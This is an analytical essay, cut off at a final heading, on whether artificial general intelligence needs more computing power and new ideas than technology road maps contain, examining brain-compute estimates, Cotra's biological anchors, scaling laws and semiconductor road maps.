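# Whether artificial general intelligence needs computing power and ideas that no technology road map contains

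## What the claim says and how to state it so that it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. Companies and governments already plan around when it might arrive, but forecasts vary widely. The earliest forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, put its arrival within one to four years. The review also includes a survey of AI researchers whose median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

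Some analysts think predictions that AGI will arrive soon are based on a mistake. In their view, AGI needs more computing power than the industry's road maps include, as well as a theory of intelligence, or at least a few decisive ideas, that nobody has. Since a company can't schedule a discovery the way it schedules the building of a data centre, they conclude that no current plan covers everything AGI needs.

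A compact version comes from Gobble (2019), in *The Road to Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Research-Technology Management*. AGI, she wrote, will likely require "paradigm-shifting technological and conceptual breakthroughs", and no intelligence can predict when those will come. Her ground is the history of the field, in which long dormant periods alternate with astonishing advances. (A 2017 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, and an earlier essay by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, belong to the same family.)

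As it stands, this claim is very hard to test. A history of sudden advances is as compatible with a breakthrough next year as with a distant one, although readers may take "unpredictable" to mean "distant". Gobble also gives no date and names no particular breakthrough in making the point, so if AGI arrived tomorrow, a defender could reply that the breakthrough had evidently just happened. The claim has to be divided into narrower claims that could turn out false.

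### Two claims in one

The hardware claim is that creating or running AGI needs computing power beyond what anyone plans to build. The concept claim is that AGI needs ideas nobody has yet identified.

Either the hardware claim or the concept claim can be true without the other. If researchers knew how to build AGI but needed a million times more machines than exist, the hardware claim would be true and the concept claim false. The reverse would be true if they had enough machines but didn't know what to run on them.

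In practice the two are tangled, because better ideas cut the compute that a task needs. Algorithmic efficiency is the term for how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Let *R* be the compute that AGI would need with the methods of some base year, *S* the physical compute available in a later year, and *g* the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has improved in between. The product *g* × *S* is the effective compute, and there is enough of it when

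*g* × *S* ≥ *R*.

For illustration, if *R* were 1,000 times today's *S*, the gap could be closed with 1,000 times as much hardware, methods 1,000 times as efficient, or ten times as much hardware and methods 100 times as efficient. The same gap can therefore be described as a shortage of machines or a shortage of ideas.

This trade is possible only if the base year's methods would reach AGI at some finite *R*, however large, as the inequality assumes. In the strong form of the concept claim, no amount of compute would be enough with present methods, so *R* has no finite value and efficiency gains have nothing to reduce. In the weak form, present methods would get there in principle but would need an absurd amount of compute, and the missing idea is whatever brings that amount within reach. People who say that AGI "needs a breakthrough" often leave open which form they mean. Evidence that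 more compute keeps producing new abilities counts heavily against the strong form but hardly at all against the weak one.

Because the hardware and concept claims are entangled, a defender of the thesis can also avoid losing the debate by switching between them. If shown that chips will be plentiful, the defender can reply that chips were never the real problem. If shown a promising new method, the defender can reply that nobody could afford to run it at scale. Either reply may be correct, but the thesis can't be tested if the defender is free to switch. The hardware claim should therefore be judged on the methods that researchers can already name, and the concept claim as if compute were ample.

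### Units of compute, and the systems that consume it

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic arithmetic step such as a multiplication. They measure computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Confusing the two is like confusing distance with speed, and it invalidates any comparison of the computing needed with the computing available.

The computation used to train a model is a total, measured in FLOP, while a machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, and converting between them requires a running time. For example, 10,000 processors that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s have a combined speed of 10^19 FLOP/s. Running without pause for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they complete about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A tenth as many processors would take 1,000 days to do the same work. The two measures are commonly confused. In a footnote on policy thresholds,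 Sarma and colleagues describe training compute as a count of operations per second. The confusion matters most in estimates that start from the human brain, because a brain's processing rate is a speed and the computation needed to create a model is a total.

Training compute is the computing power a developer uses once, to create a model. Inference compute is the computing power used each time the model runs. A model might be feasible to train but require too much compute to run, or the reverse, so the hardware claim needs separate figures for training and inference, covering both the compute required and the compute available.

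Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers, over many examples, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

A large language model is a very big neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Today's chatbots and software agents run on these models, usually after further training that rewards useful answers.

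A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's prediction error falls as compute, model size and data grow. Developers can use it to estimate a larger model's error before paying to train it, but they can't tell from that error alone which skills the model will have.

Much of the disagreement over the thesis is about whether new skills keep appearing as error falls. Compute can substitute for many new ideas if they do, but not if some necessary skill stays absent however low the error goes.

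### What a road map is, and what it means to be missing from one

The phrase "beyond what is planned" has to refer to some plan, and the chip industry has the best-developed one. The US Semiconductor Industry Association produced national road maps in 1992, 1994 and 1997, then joined with its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to produce the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) in 1999, according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007). Working groups of experts from chip makers, their suppliers, government research bodies and universities set technical targets for each year, up to 15 years ahead.

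What makes these tables useful for judging AGI is the colour of the cells. In 2007 a target could carry any of four marks:

- manufacturable solutions exist, and companies are optimising them (white);
- manufacturable solutions are known (yellow), so development remains to be done, but experts are confident that it will finish in time for production;
- interim solutions are known, so that production can start on time with a work-around;
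- manufacturable solutions are *not* known (red).

The number of marks has varied. Semiconductor Digest describes the tables in the 1998 update as having only three labels, for solutions that exist, solutions that companies are pursuing, and no known solutions. The ITRS ran until 2015, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*, and was replaced by the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which the engineering association IEEE publishes. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020), the chapter on printing circuit patterns onto silicon, still used white, yellow and red.

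People in the industry called the red region the "Red Brick Wall". The ITRS committee intended a red number as a warning, and said that reading it as a target on its way to fulfilment "would be a serious mistake". Some red values were ones that the industry expected to reach eventually, perhaps late, though it had little confidence in any solution then on offer. Others were ones that it expected never to reach, because progress would end there or because a work-around would make the value irrelevant.

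Some obstacles on past road maps were overcome, and others stopped mattering. IEEE reported in 2020 that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with light of very short wavelength, had been on road maps since 2001 before chip makers used it in high-volume production. Its name and principle were well known throughout that wait of nearly two decades. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) described it as well established. A type of vertical transistor that the lithography team had judged a particular challenge in 2017 was absent from the 2020 device plans, so that challenge no longer needed to be solved.

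Red cells were also common. An ITRS summary from the early 2000s put most of the red areas within five years. The industry went on shrinking its circuits for many years afterwards, so it would have been a mistake to read "no known solution" as a forecast of failure.

The committee used the ITRS tables to set out what the industry would have to develop to keep up its historical pace, so that research money would go to the right places. It did not offer them as forecasts. Companies then measured themselves against the targets, and the committee conceded that the road map had become, to a certain extent, a self-fulfilling prophecy.

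"No road map contains what AGI needs" could mean that a road map lists a requirement but marks it red, because no manufacturable solution is known, or that no road map lists the requirement at all. Hardware requirements are listed. The More Moore part of IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) sets physical, electrical and reliability requirements for logic and memory over 15 years, though these describe the chips and not how many anyone will buy. A theory of intelligence would not belong among such requirements, so its absence from them isn't evidence of anything. Somebody has to list the required ideas separately and then grade them.

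Three grades are enough for that job, and they follow the chip industry's closely.

| Grade | Nearest mark in the chip road maps | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| In use | White | Working systems already rely on the technology at the level required |
| Known but unproven | Yellow, and interim solutions | Researchers can name a method and have shown it working in some form, short of the level required |
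| Not known | Red | Nobody can name a method that commands reasonable confidence |

The middle grade is weaker than the yellow grade on chip road maps, on which it is modeled. Yellow means that experts are confident the solution will arrive on schedule, and nothing in AI research justifies adopting that confidence in full. The lowest grade keeps the ITRS wording about *reasonable* confidence, so a proposal on paper isn't enough to move a technology out of it.

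Another rule, for combinations of known methods, comes from the chip makers. In 2020 the lithography team at IEEE graded features that would need EUV together with double patterning, a technique that builds up one layer of a circuit in two passes. Factories already used both, but separately. The team marked the combination yellow, reasoning that joining them was a question of cost, not feasibility. Applied to AI, the rule counts a combination of methods that each work as known but unproven, not as a missing idea. This is more contestable for AI than for optics because two learning methods can interfere with each other in unforeseen ways, which is a good reason to withhold the top grade until someone has made the combination work.

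### Which AGI?

Whether the thesis is right also depends on the definition of "AGI". Sarma and colleagues list eight, and the thesis is much more likely to be right under some than under others.

Under the *economic* definition, which OpenAI uses in its founding charter, AGI is a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Only the output counts, so a missing capability matters only if it stops work from getting done. A system with a poor memory, for example, still qualifies if it can rely on written notes and do the work well enough.

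A *top-expert* definition requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Under this definition, the concept claim is true if nobody knows how to make a machine learn as well as an expert, no matter how much money the machine earns.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare an AI system's cognitive profile with that of a well-educated adult, across ten domains from a standard psychological theory of human abilities. In October 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent, with critical deficits in areas such as long-term memory. Newer models have appeared since. The percentages don't show how much of the work is done, because the remaining points may take more or less work than the earlier ones. For example, one domain at zero might need a new idea while all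 the others need only more compute.

Definitions based on *autonomous goal pursuit* require a system to form and pursue complex goals in many domains without a person specifying the methods. A system that did most paid work, but only on instruction, would meet the economic definition of AGI while lacking an essential part of this one.

A single term can have several meanings. Sarma and colleagues explain "high-level machine intelligence", a common term in surveys of researchers, in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as systems that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. The first standard is much higher. Language models drafted most of their text, with the researchers directing and checking, so such details deserve a second look. Wording can change a forecast by decades. In one survey, the median date for high-level machine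 intelligence was 2047, which was 69 years before the date for full automation of labour.

They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so nobody knows how long the gap will be for AI. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

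The distinction between AGI's existence and its deployment matters for the hardware claim. To show that AGI exists, a laboratory needs one successful training run and enough inference compute for a few copies. Putting the system to work across an economy might take enough inference compute for many millions of copies. Technology road maps could therefore contain enough computing power to create AGI but not enough to deploy it widely.

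From here on, unless a source uses another definition, AGI means an AI system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level, and the question is when such a system first exists. The word "cognitive" excludes robotics, which Sarma and colleagues' own version does not do explicitly. This definition judges a system by its output rather than its inner workings, and it makes the thesis somewhat harder to defend than the top-expert or cognitive-profile definitions would. A known weakness is that nobody has specified how much work counts as "most", so people could argue at length over a borderline system.

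### What would refute each half

The hardware claim now reads: *with methods that are in use or known but unproven, AGI needs more effective compute, for training or for inference, than chip road maps and building plans will supply within their horizon.* A developer would refute it by using those methods to train and run a system that meets the definition of AGI on machines within those plans. Without such a demonstration, the claim would have very little support left if the whole plausible range of estimates for the compute needed fell below the projected supply. It would be weaker, but still plausible, if the middle of the range fell below the supply and the top did not. If a wholly new idea cut the compute required and AGI followed, the hardware claim would survive because it covers only methods in use or already known. The concept claim would also have been right, and the discovery would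 have come early.

The testable form of the concept claim is that *at least one capability that AGI requires is graded "not known" on a list with today's date*. Without the date, anyone could look back at a success and find a new idea somewhere in it. An AGI built entirely by enlarging, tuning and combining methods on the list would refute the claim. Until such a system exists, critics can only weaken the claim by moving capabilities up from "not known" one at a time, and it stands as long as one required capability keeps that grade. This seems to give defenders a great advantage, but they must also argue that the capability is required, meaning that a system couldn't do most cognitive work without it and that no work-around would serve. A necessary skill that stayed flat through very large increases in compute while prediction error kept falling would be evidence for the claim.

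Gobble's point about timing is separate from both. Breakthroughs might be necessary and still be roughly predictable, just as an insurer can predict accident rates without foreseeing any particular accident. A forecaster with a good record of estimating the probability that advances of this kind will happen by given dates would count against her point. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to establish such a record.

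## Estimating the computing power a human-level system would need

The hardware claim depends on *R*, the compute that AGI would need if it were built with the methods of some base year. Nobody can measure *R* before AGI exists, so researchers estimate it from the human brain and from the rate at which language models improve as they grow.

The brain's estimated computing speed, in FLOP/s, is relevant to the compute needed to run a human-level system. Estimating the compute needed to train one requires further assumptions, and the estimates vary enormously because of them.

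### The brain's processing rate

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that the retina checks about a million patches of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 computer instructions to check one patch, so matching the retina takes

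10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while running at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is about a thirtieth of his estimate, so the two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought this plausible but had no measurement of it, and almost any estimate would pass the check with a suitable choice of fraction.

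The scaling from retina to brain is shaky too. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate of 10^13, which he got by scaling up by the number of neurons instead of by size. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) would give only 10^12.

The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting, as Joseph Carlsmith pointed out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a later report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation.

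He puts most weight on the *mechanistic method*, which counts signals between brain cells. A neuron sends out electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith judged that a typical neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each spike at each synapse gives

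10^14–10^15 synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second × 1–100 FLOP = 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s.

Modelling what makes each neuron spike adds an amount in the same range. The weakest assumption is that this total also covers everything else the brain does, including learning and slower chemical signalling. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, mentions one very detailed neuron model that could raise the total to about 10^21 FLOP/s.

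The *functional method* is Moravec's approach with newer software. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. If fully human-level recognition took 100 times as much and occupied 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity, matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and the other values he tries give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The same method gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s when applied to recent neural-network models of the retina.

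The *limit method* relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Ordinary FLOP erase bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This isn't a strict upper limit on what matching the brain requires, since the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP. The *communication method* estimates how fast the brain moves information, then uses the FLOP/s of computers that move information at a similar rate. One such estimate came to between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith had not vetted it.

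He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that matching it requires more than 10^21. He compared such estimates to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough but not the fewest that would do. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that the way he found his experts may have favoured low figures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the brain much higher, at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*.

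If Carlsmith's central figure is about right, computers have been fast enough to *run* a human-level system for years. In 2020 a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could reach up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17, above the top of his mechanistic range. Memory could be a tighter limit than processing speed. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapse strengths in a brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

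### Krauss's argument from energy

The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a human-level computer was a long way off because of the power it would need. With the electronics of the day, he wrote, a machine with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, which is within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. The brain uses about 10 watts, so matching it would require energy efficiency to improve by a factor of 10^12, or about 40 doublings. Krauss assumed three years for each doubling, or 120 years in total.

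Krauss's passage doesn't give a processing rate for the brain, so Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, worked backwards to find one. Computers at the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, which means that 10 terawatts would pay for

10^13 watts ÷ (2.5 × 10^-8 joules per operation) = 4 × 10^20 operations per second.

That is higher than most published estimates and 400,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Krauss's result also depends on averaging over the world's computers, many of them old. Sandberg cites a graphics processor of the period that used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP. At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 40 kilowatts and 10^17 takes 4 megawatts, which a data centre can supply. Krauss's doubling time is also too long, since the energy used per operation had been halving every 1.57 years. Forty doublings at that pace take about 63 years, not 120.

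Sandberg also objects to the assumption that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. A person may need an hour to add up a thousand numbers, which a computer does in microseconds. Even a faithful imitation of the brain may not need all of the brain's detail. The standard equations for a neuron take about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model by Izhikevich takes 13.

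This answer defeats Krauss's argument without establishing a low figure. The energy the brain uses shows that 20 watts is enough for one kind of system, and how far AI could do better or worse remains unknown. (Sandberg's own physical limit for a 20-watt brain, 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second, is about twice Carlsmith's. The standard formula at body temperature supports the lower one.)

### Cotra's biological anchors for training compute

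Training takes far more compute than running the finished model. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP on each image but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate from biology how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model (*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, 2020). The many copies of such a model would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described the model as general-purpose but "not necessarily full blown AGI". She therefore estimated *R* for a related target that may be somewhat easier to reach than AGI.

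An *anchor* is a known quantity from which to start such an estimate. The lowest is the processing a brain does between birth and the age of about 32, when Cotra assumes that a person reaches peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

The highest counts the processing of all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was comparable to a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she credited with 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

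10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Between these extremes are four anchors that use the brain's speed to set the size of the model, then ask how much data a model of that size needs. Their common formula is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *n*.

*F* is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra centred her estimate on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. *n* is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). *H* is the *effective horizon length*, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This takes no more than about a second if the model is predicting the next word, but could take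 years if it is running a company.

The table gives Cotra's medians and weights as reported in *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn about as efficiently as a growing child, after an adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
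| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training must repeat the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are too low | no figure | 10% |

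The horizon is the weakest assumption in the middle of the table. Moving from the short to the long horizon multiplies the median by ten million, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Long horizons matter if a system has to learn how to acquire complex skills over months, because judging each attempt takes months of simulated experience. They matter much less if abilities learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

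The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through compact genomes, not through every possible brain. The human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, so the anchor assumes a model that runs at the same very high speed but has very few parameters to learn. Cotra tested this idea on mice, whose genomes are about the same size. If the anchor were right, a mouse-sized model that could learn new video games would have cost only about $2 million to train, but various attempts at that kind of learning had failed. She took this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

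The evolution anchor counts only the processing inside nervous systems, but repeating evolution on a computer would also mean simulating a world for the animals to live in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this omission makes the figure doubtful as an upper bound, even though natural selection did produce human intelligence. On the other hand, Cotra notes that researchers could reduce the computation needed by improving on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations or less noisy measures of success.

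### The lifetime anchor against real training runs

The unadjusted lifetime anchor is low enough to test against real models. Training for Google's PaLM had passed 10^24 FLOP by May 2022. As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 500 times the computation a brain performs in 32 years, by Cotra's figures, but Grok 4 could not do most economically valuable cognitive work at human level.

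The anchor may be too low. For 32 years of brain activity to equal the computation used to train Grok 4, the brain would have to perform 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's mechanistic range but well below the figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders prefer. The calculation also leaves out what a child inherits. Babies may be born with a head start in recognising faces, grasping the structure of language and understanding how objects behave, all of which Cotra lists as possible products of evolution. A machine without that head start has to learn these skills in training.

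Another possibility is that present methods learn far less from each operation than brains do. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which Cotra equates to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience. If the anchor is an accurate estimate of what an efficient learner needs, a method that learned as a brain does could cut *R* by a factor of hundreds or more. Whether such a method counts as a missing idea is part of the concept claim.

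The comparison also depends on how AGI is defined. A large language model can answer questions about far more subjects than any 32-year-old, so it would outscore the person on a test of breadth, but it would fail at parts of an ordinary job. Some of the 500-fold excess may have gone toward abilities that no human has and AGI doesn't require. These explanations are compatible, and the comparison alone can't show how much each contributes.

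Cotra used 10^24 only as a starting point for her forecast. She first multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. She based the factor partly on the amount of data that existing models needed and partly on an informal comparison of human technology with nature, in which artefacts tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. This adjustment put the median at 10^27. She then reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already, so she raised the median to 10^28.

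Grok 4's run used about half of the intermediate figure of 10^27. Cotra's numbers assume 2020 methods, so a doubling of algorithmic efficiency by 2025 would close that gap. Reaching an estimate's median without success is only modest evidence against the estimate, which already allowed an even chance that the true requirement was higher. Grok 4 is therefore strong evidence against the raw lifetime anchor but only weak evidence against the adjusted one.

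### The Direct Approach: extrapolating prediction error

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a method in 2023 that leaves the brain out altogether. Their Direct Approach extrapolates a scaling law, and the best-known law of this kind comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the other quantities from experiments, with *A* about 406, *B* about 411, α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is never fully predictable. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

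The Direct Approach uses the avoidable part of the loss, *L* − *E*, to work out how hard it is to tell the model's writing from a person's. Imagine an ideal judge who reads human text and calculates the odds that a person, and not the model, wrote it. Each token adds *L* − *E*, on average, to the natural logarithm of those odds. The judge therefore reaches odds of ten to one after about

2.3 / (*L* − *E*) tokens,

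since 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Human readers are worse at this than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu included a factor for how much more text they need. A model that can keep up the imitation for the length of a scientific paper, the argument goes, can do the thinking that goes into writing one. The compute this takes is meant as an upper bound, because there may be cheaper ways to get the same ability.

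The estimate is extremely sensitive to the length of the text and the skill of the judge. With the constants above and the best split between parameters and data, fooling an ideal judge for the length of a 10,000-token paper takes about 3 × 10^43 FLOP, which is more than the evolution anchor. If human readers need 50 times as much text as the ideal judge (an illustrative number), the requirement drops to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Making the text ten times longer multiplies the compute by about three million. Even the lower figure requires roughly 10^17 tokens of training data, half a million times what GPT-3 used, and is valid only if the scaling law holds far beyond the models used to fit it.

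Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. A model with almost no avoidable loss could continue any human text as a person might, including expert reasoning. A lower loss alone implies much less, because loss is averaged over every token and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose that one token in a thousand decides whether an argument is right. Raising the model's probability of choosing that token correctly from 10 to 90 percent lowers the average loss by only about 0.002, when the total is around 2. Slightly better prediction of punctuation and common phrases could lower it by the same amount. Cotra likewise expected language models to make more mistakes in the logic of a long story than in its grammar, since they get more practice at grammar.

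The test conditions differ from real work, too. Developers measure loss while the model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, but a model working alone has to continue from its own earlier output, including its mistakes. Text also tends to record the finished result of work rather than the failed attempts behind it.

None of this shows that the Direct Approach's figure is too low. Further training that rewards correct answers can add skills without making a model better at imitating human text. A system might therefore do most cognitive work while its writing was still easy to tell from a person's, and the true *R* would then be far below the bound.

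### Whether biology constrains machines at all

In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, rejected forecasting AI from biological quantities. He argued that a machine will not use computation the way a brain does, so the number of operations in a brain, or in the history of life, does not determine how many the machine needs. The same reasoning applies to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks that AGI should have arrived once computers could draw 20 watts.

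According to Astral Codex Ten's *Bio Anchors*, he conceded, with some embarrassment, that if one must use an anchor, it should lie somewhere between a human childhood and evolution. He also thought that Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training. That is a little unfair, since Moravec expected large factory computers, perhaps with 1,000 times a robot's power, to process the training data and pass on the results. But Moravec didn't estimate how many operations this would take.

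Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, called Cotra's forecast the most informative of its kind, with some caveats, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. In reply to the objection, he said the anchors are useful for bounding the answer, not pinpointing it. They can identify amounts of compute that would be surprisingly small or more than enough, but they can't show how an AI will work. On the blog, he also pointed to conclusions that need fewer assumptions than a date does, such as that models would probably become comparable in size to the human brain within a decade or so.

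Karnofsky's reply works better for the top of the range than for the bottom. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so a large enough simulation of it should produce something similar. This suggests that *R* is finite even with known methods, which counts against the strong form of the concept claim. But 10^41 FLOP might not be enough, because the environment would have to be simulated too.

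Biology sets no firm lower limit on the computing power needed, because a machine might learn more efficiently than a child. Failed attempts are better evidence about the minimum. Grok 4 shows that about 5 × 10^26 FLOP was not enough to reach human level with the methods its developers used, and this doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power.

The bounds are still very far apart. AGI needs about 20 times the compute of Grok 4's training run if *R* is near 10^28 FLOP, and about 200 billion times as much if *R* is near 10^38. The anchors can therefore undermine an argument that AGI needs more compute than anyone could ever assemble. They are much less useful against the narrower claim that AGI needs more compute than current road maps include, because whether that claim is true depends on where in the range *R* lies.

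## Projecting the computing power that will exist and finding where the road maps end

The other side of the inequality is *S*, the physical compute available in a given year. Forecasters have much more evidence about *S* than about *R*. Chip makers announce their plans, utilities publish demand forecasts, and satellites can photograph any data centre big enough to matter. But nobody can observe how long buyers will keep spending more each year.

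### Where the growth comes from

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes this growth to two trends. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for one decade. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 3.75 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval from 4 to 6.

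Developers have also run their machines for longer. The length of notable training runs has risen by about 20 percent a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, a study from August 2024. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model for 72 days. Epoch doubts that runs will exceed a year, because a lab in the middle of a long run can't adopt the better methods that appear in the meantime. Going from 72 days to a year multiplies the total by five, but a developer can only do it once. (If "investment" means the cost of a run rather than the cost of the machines, it already includes the longer running time, and counting both would be a mistake.)

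Spending therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the 3.75-fold annual growth on a logarithmic scale, and it's the part with the shortest history.

The computing speed that chips deliver per watt has grown by a factor of only about 1.28 a year, more slowly than their speed per dollar, so the power needed to run a dollar's worth of chips rises every year. Epoch estimates that it will be twice as high in 2030 as it was in 2024.

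### What the chip road maps contain

Chip road maps set targets for transistors, and their end dates vary by publisher. The tables in IEEE's 2024 road map cover 15 years, to about 2039. In 2022 imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip processes with the major manufacturers, outlined transistor generations to 2036. Manufacturers make public commitments for much shorter periods. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced in April 2025 that its A14 process would enter production in 2028.

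TSMC said that its A14 process would use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed than its N2 process, which entered production about three years earlier. Speed per watt would therefore rise by at most 13 percent a year, about half the historical rate. The rest has to come from other sources, such as chip designs suited to neural networks, tighter packaging, or arithmetic with fewer digits. Dropping from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's speed, for example, but designers will run out of digits to drop. The 1.5-fold improvement in compute per dollar is thus a long-standing trend that no manufacturer has promised to continue.

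The later steps in imec's sequence are the least certain. One step, which imec placed in the early 2030s, is to stack the two types of transistor in a circuit one on top of the other. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all presented working stacked transistors at a conference in December 2023, so that step is known but unproven. The last step is to make the transistor's channel from a material only a few atoms thick. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a simple processor this way in 2025, but it had about 5,900 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. A chip maker could reasonably colour that target red, but on the looser three-grade scale it is known but unproven.

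A 15-year road map always stops 15 years out, so its end doesn't mean the end of progress. For the hardware claim, the horizon of building plans, which give the number of chips that will be in one place, is more important and much shorter.

### Epoch's 2024 forecast for 2030

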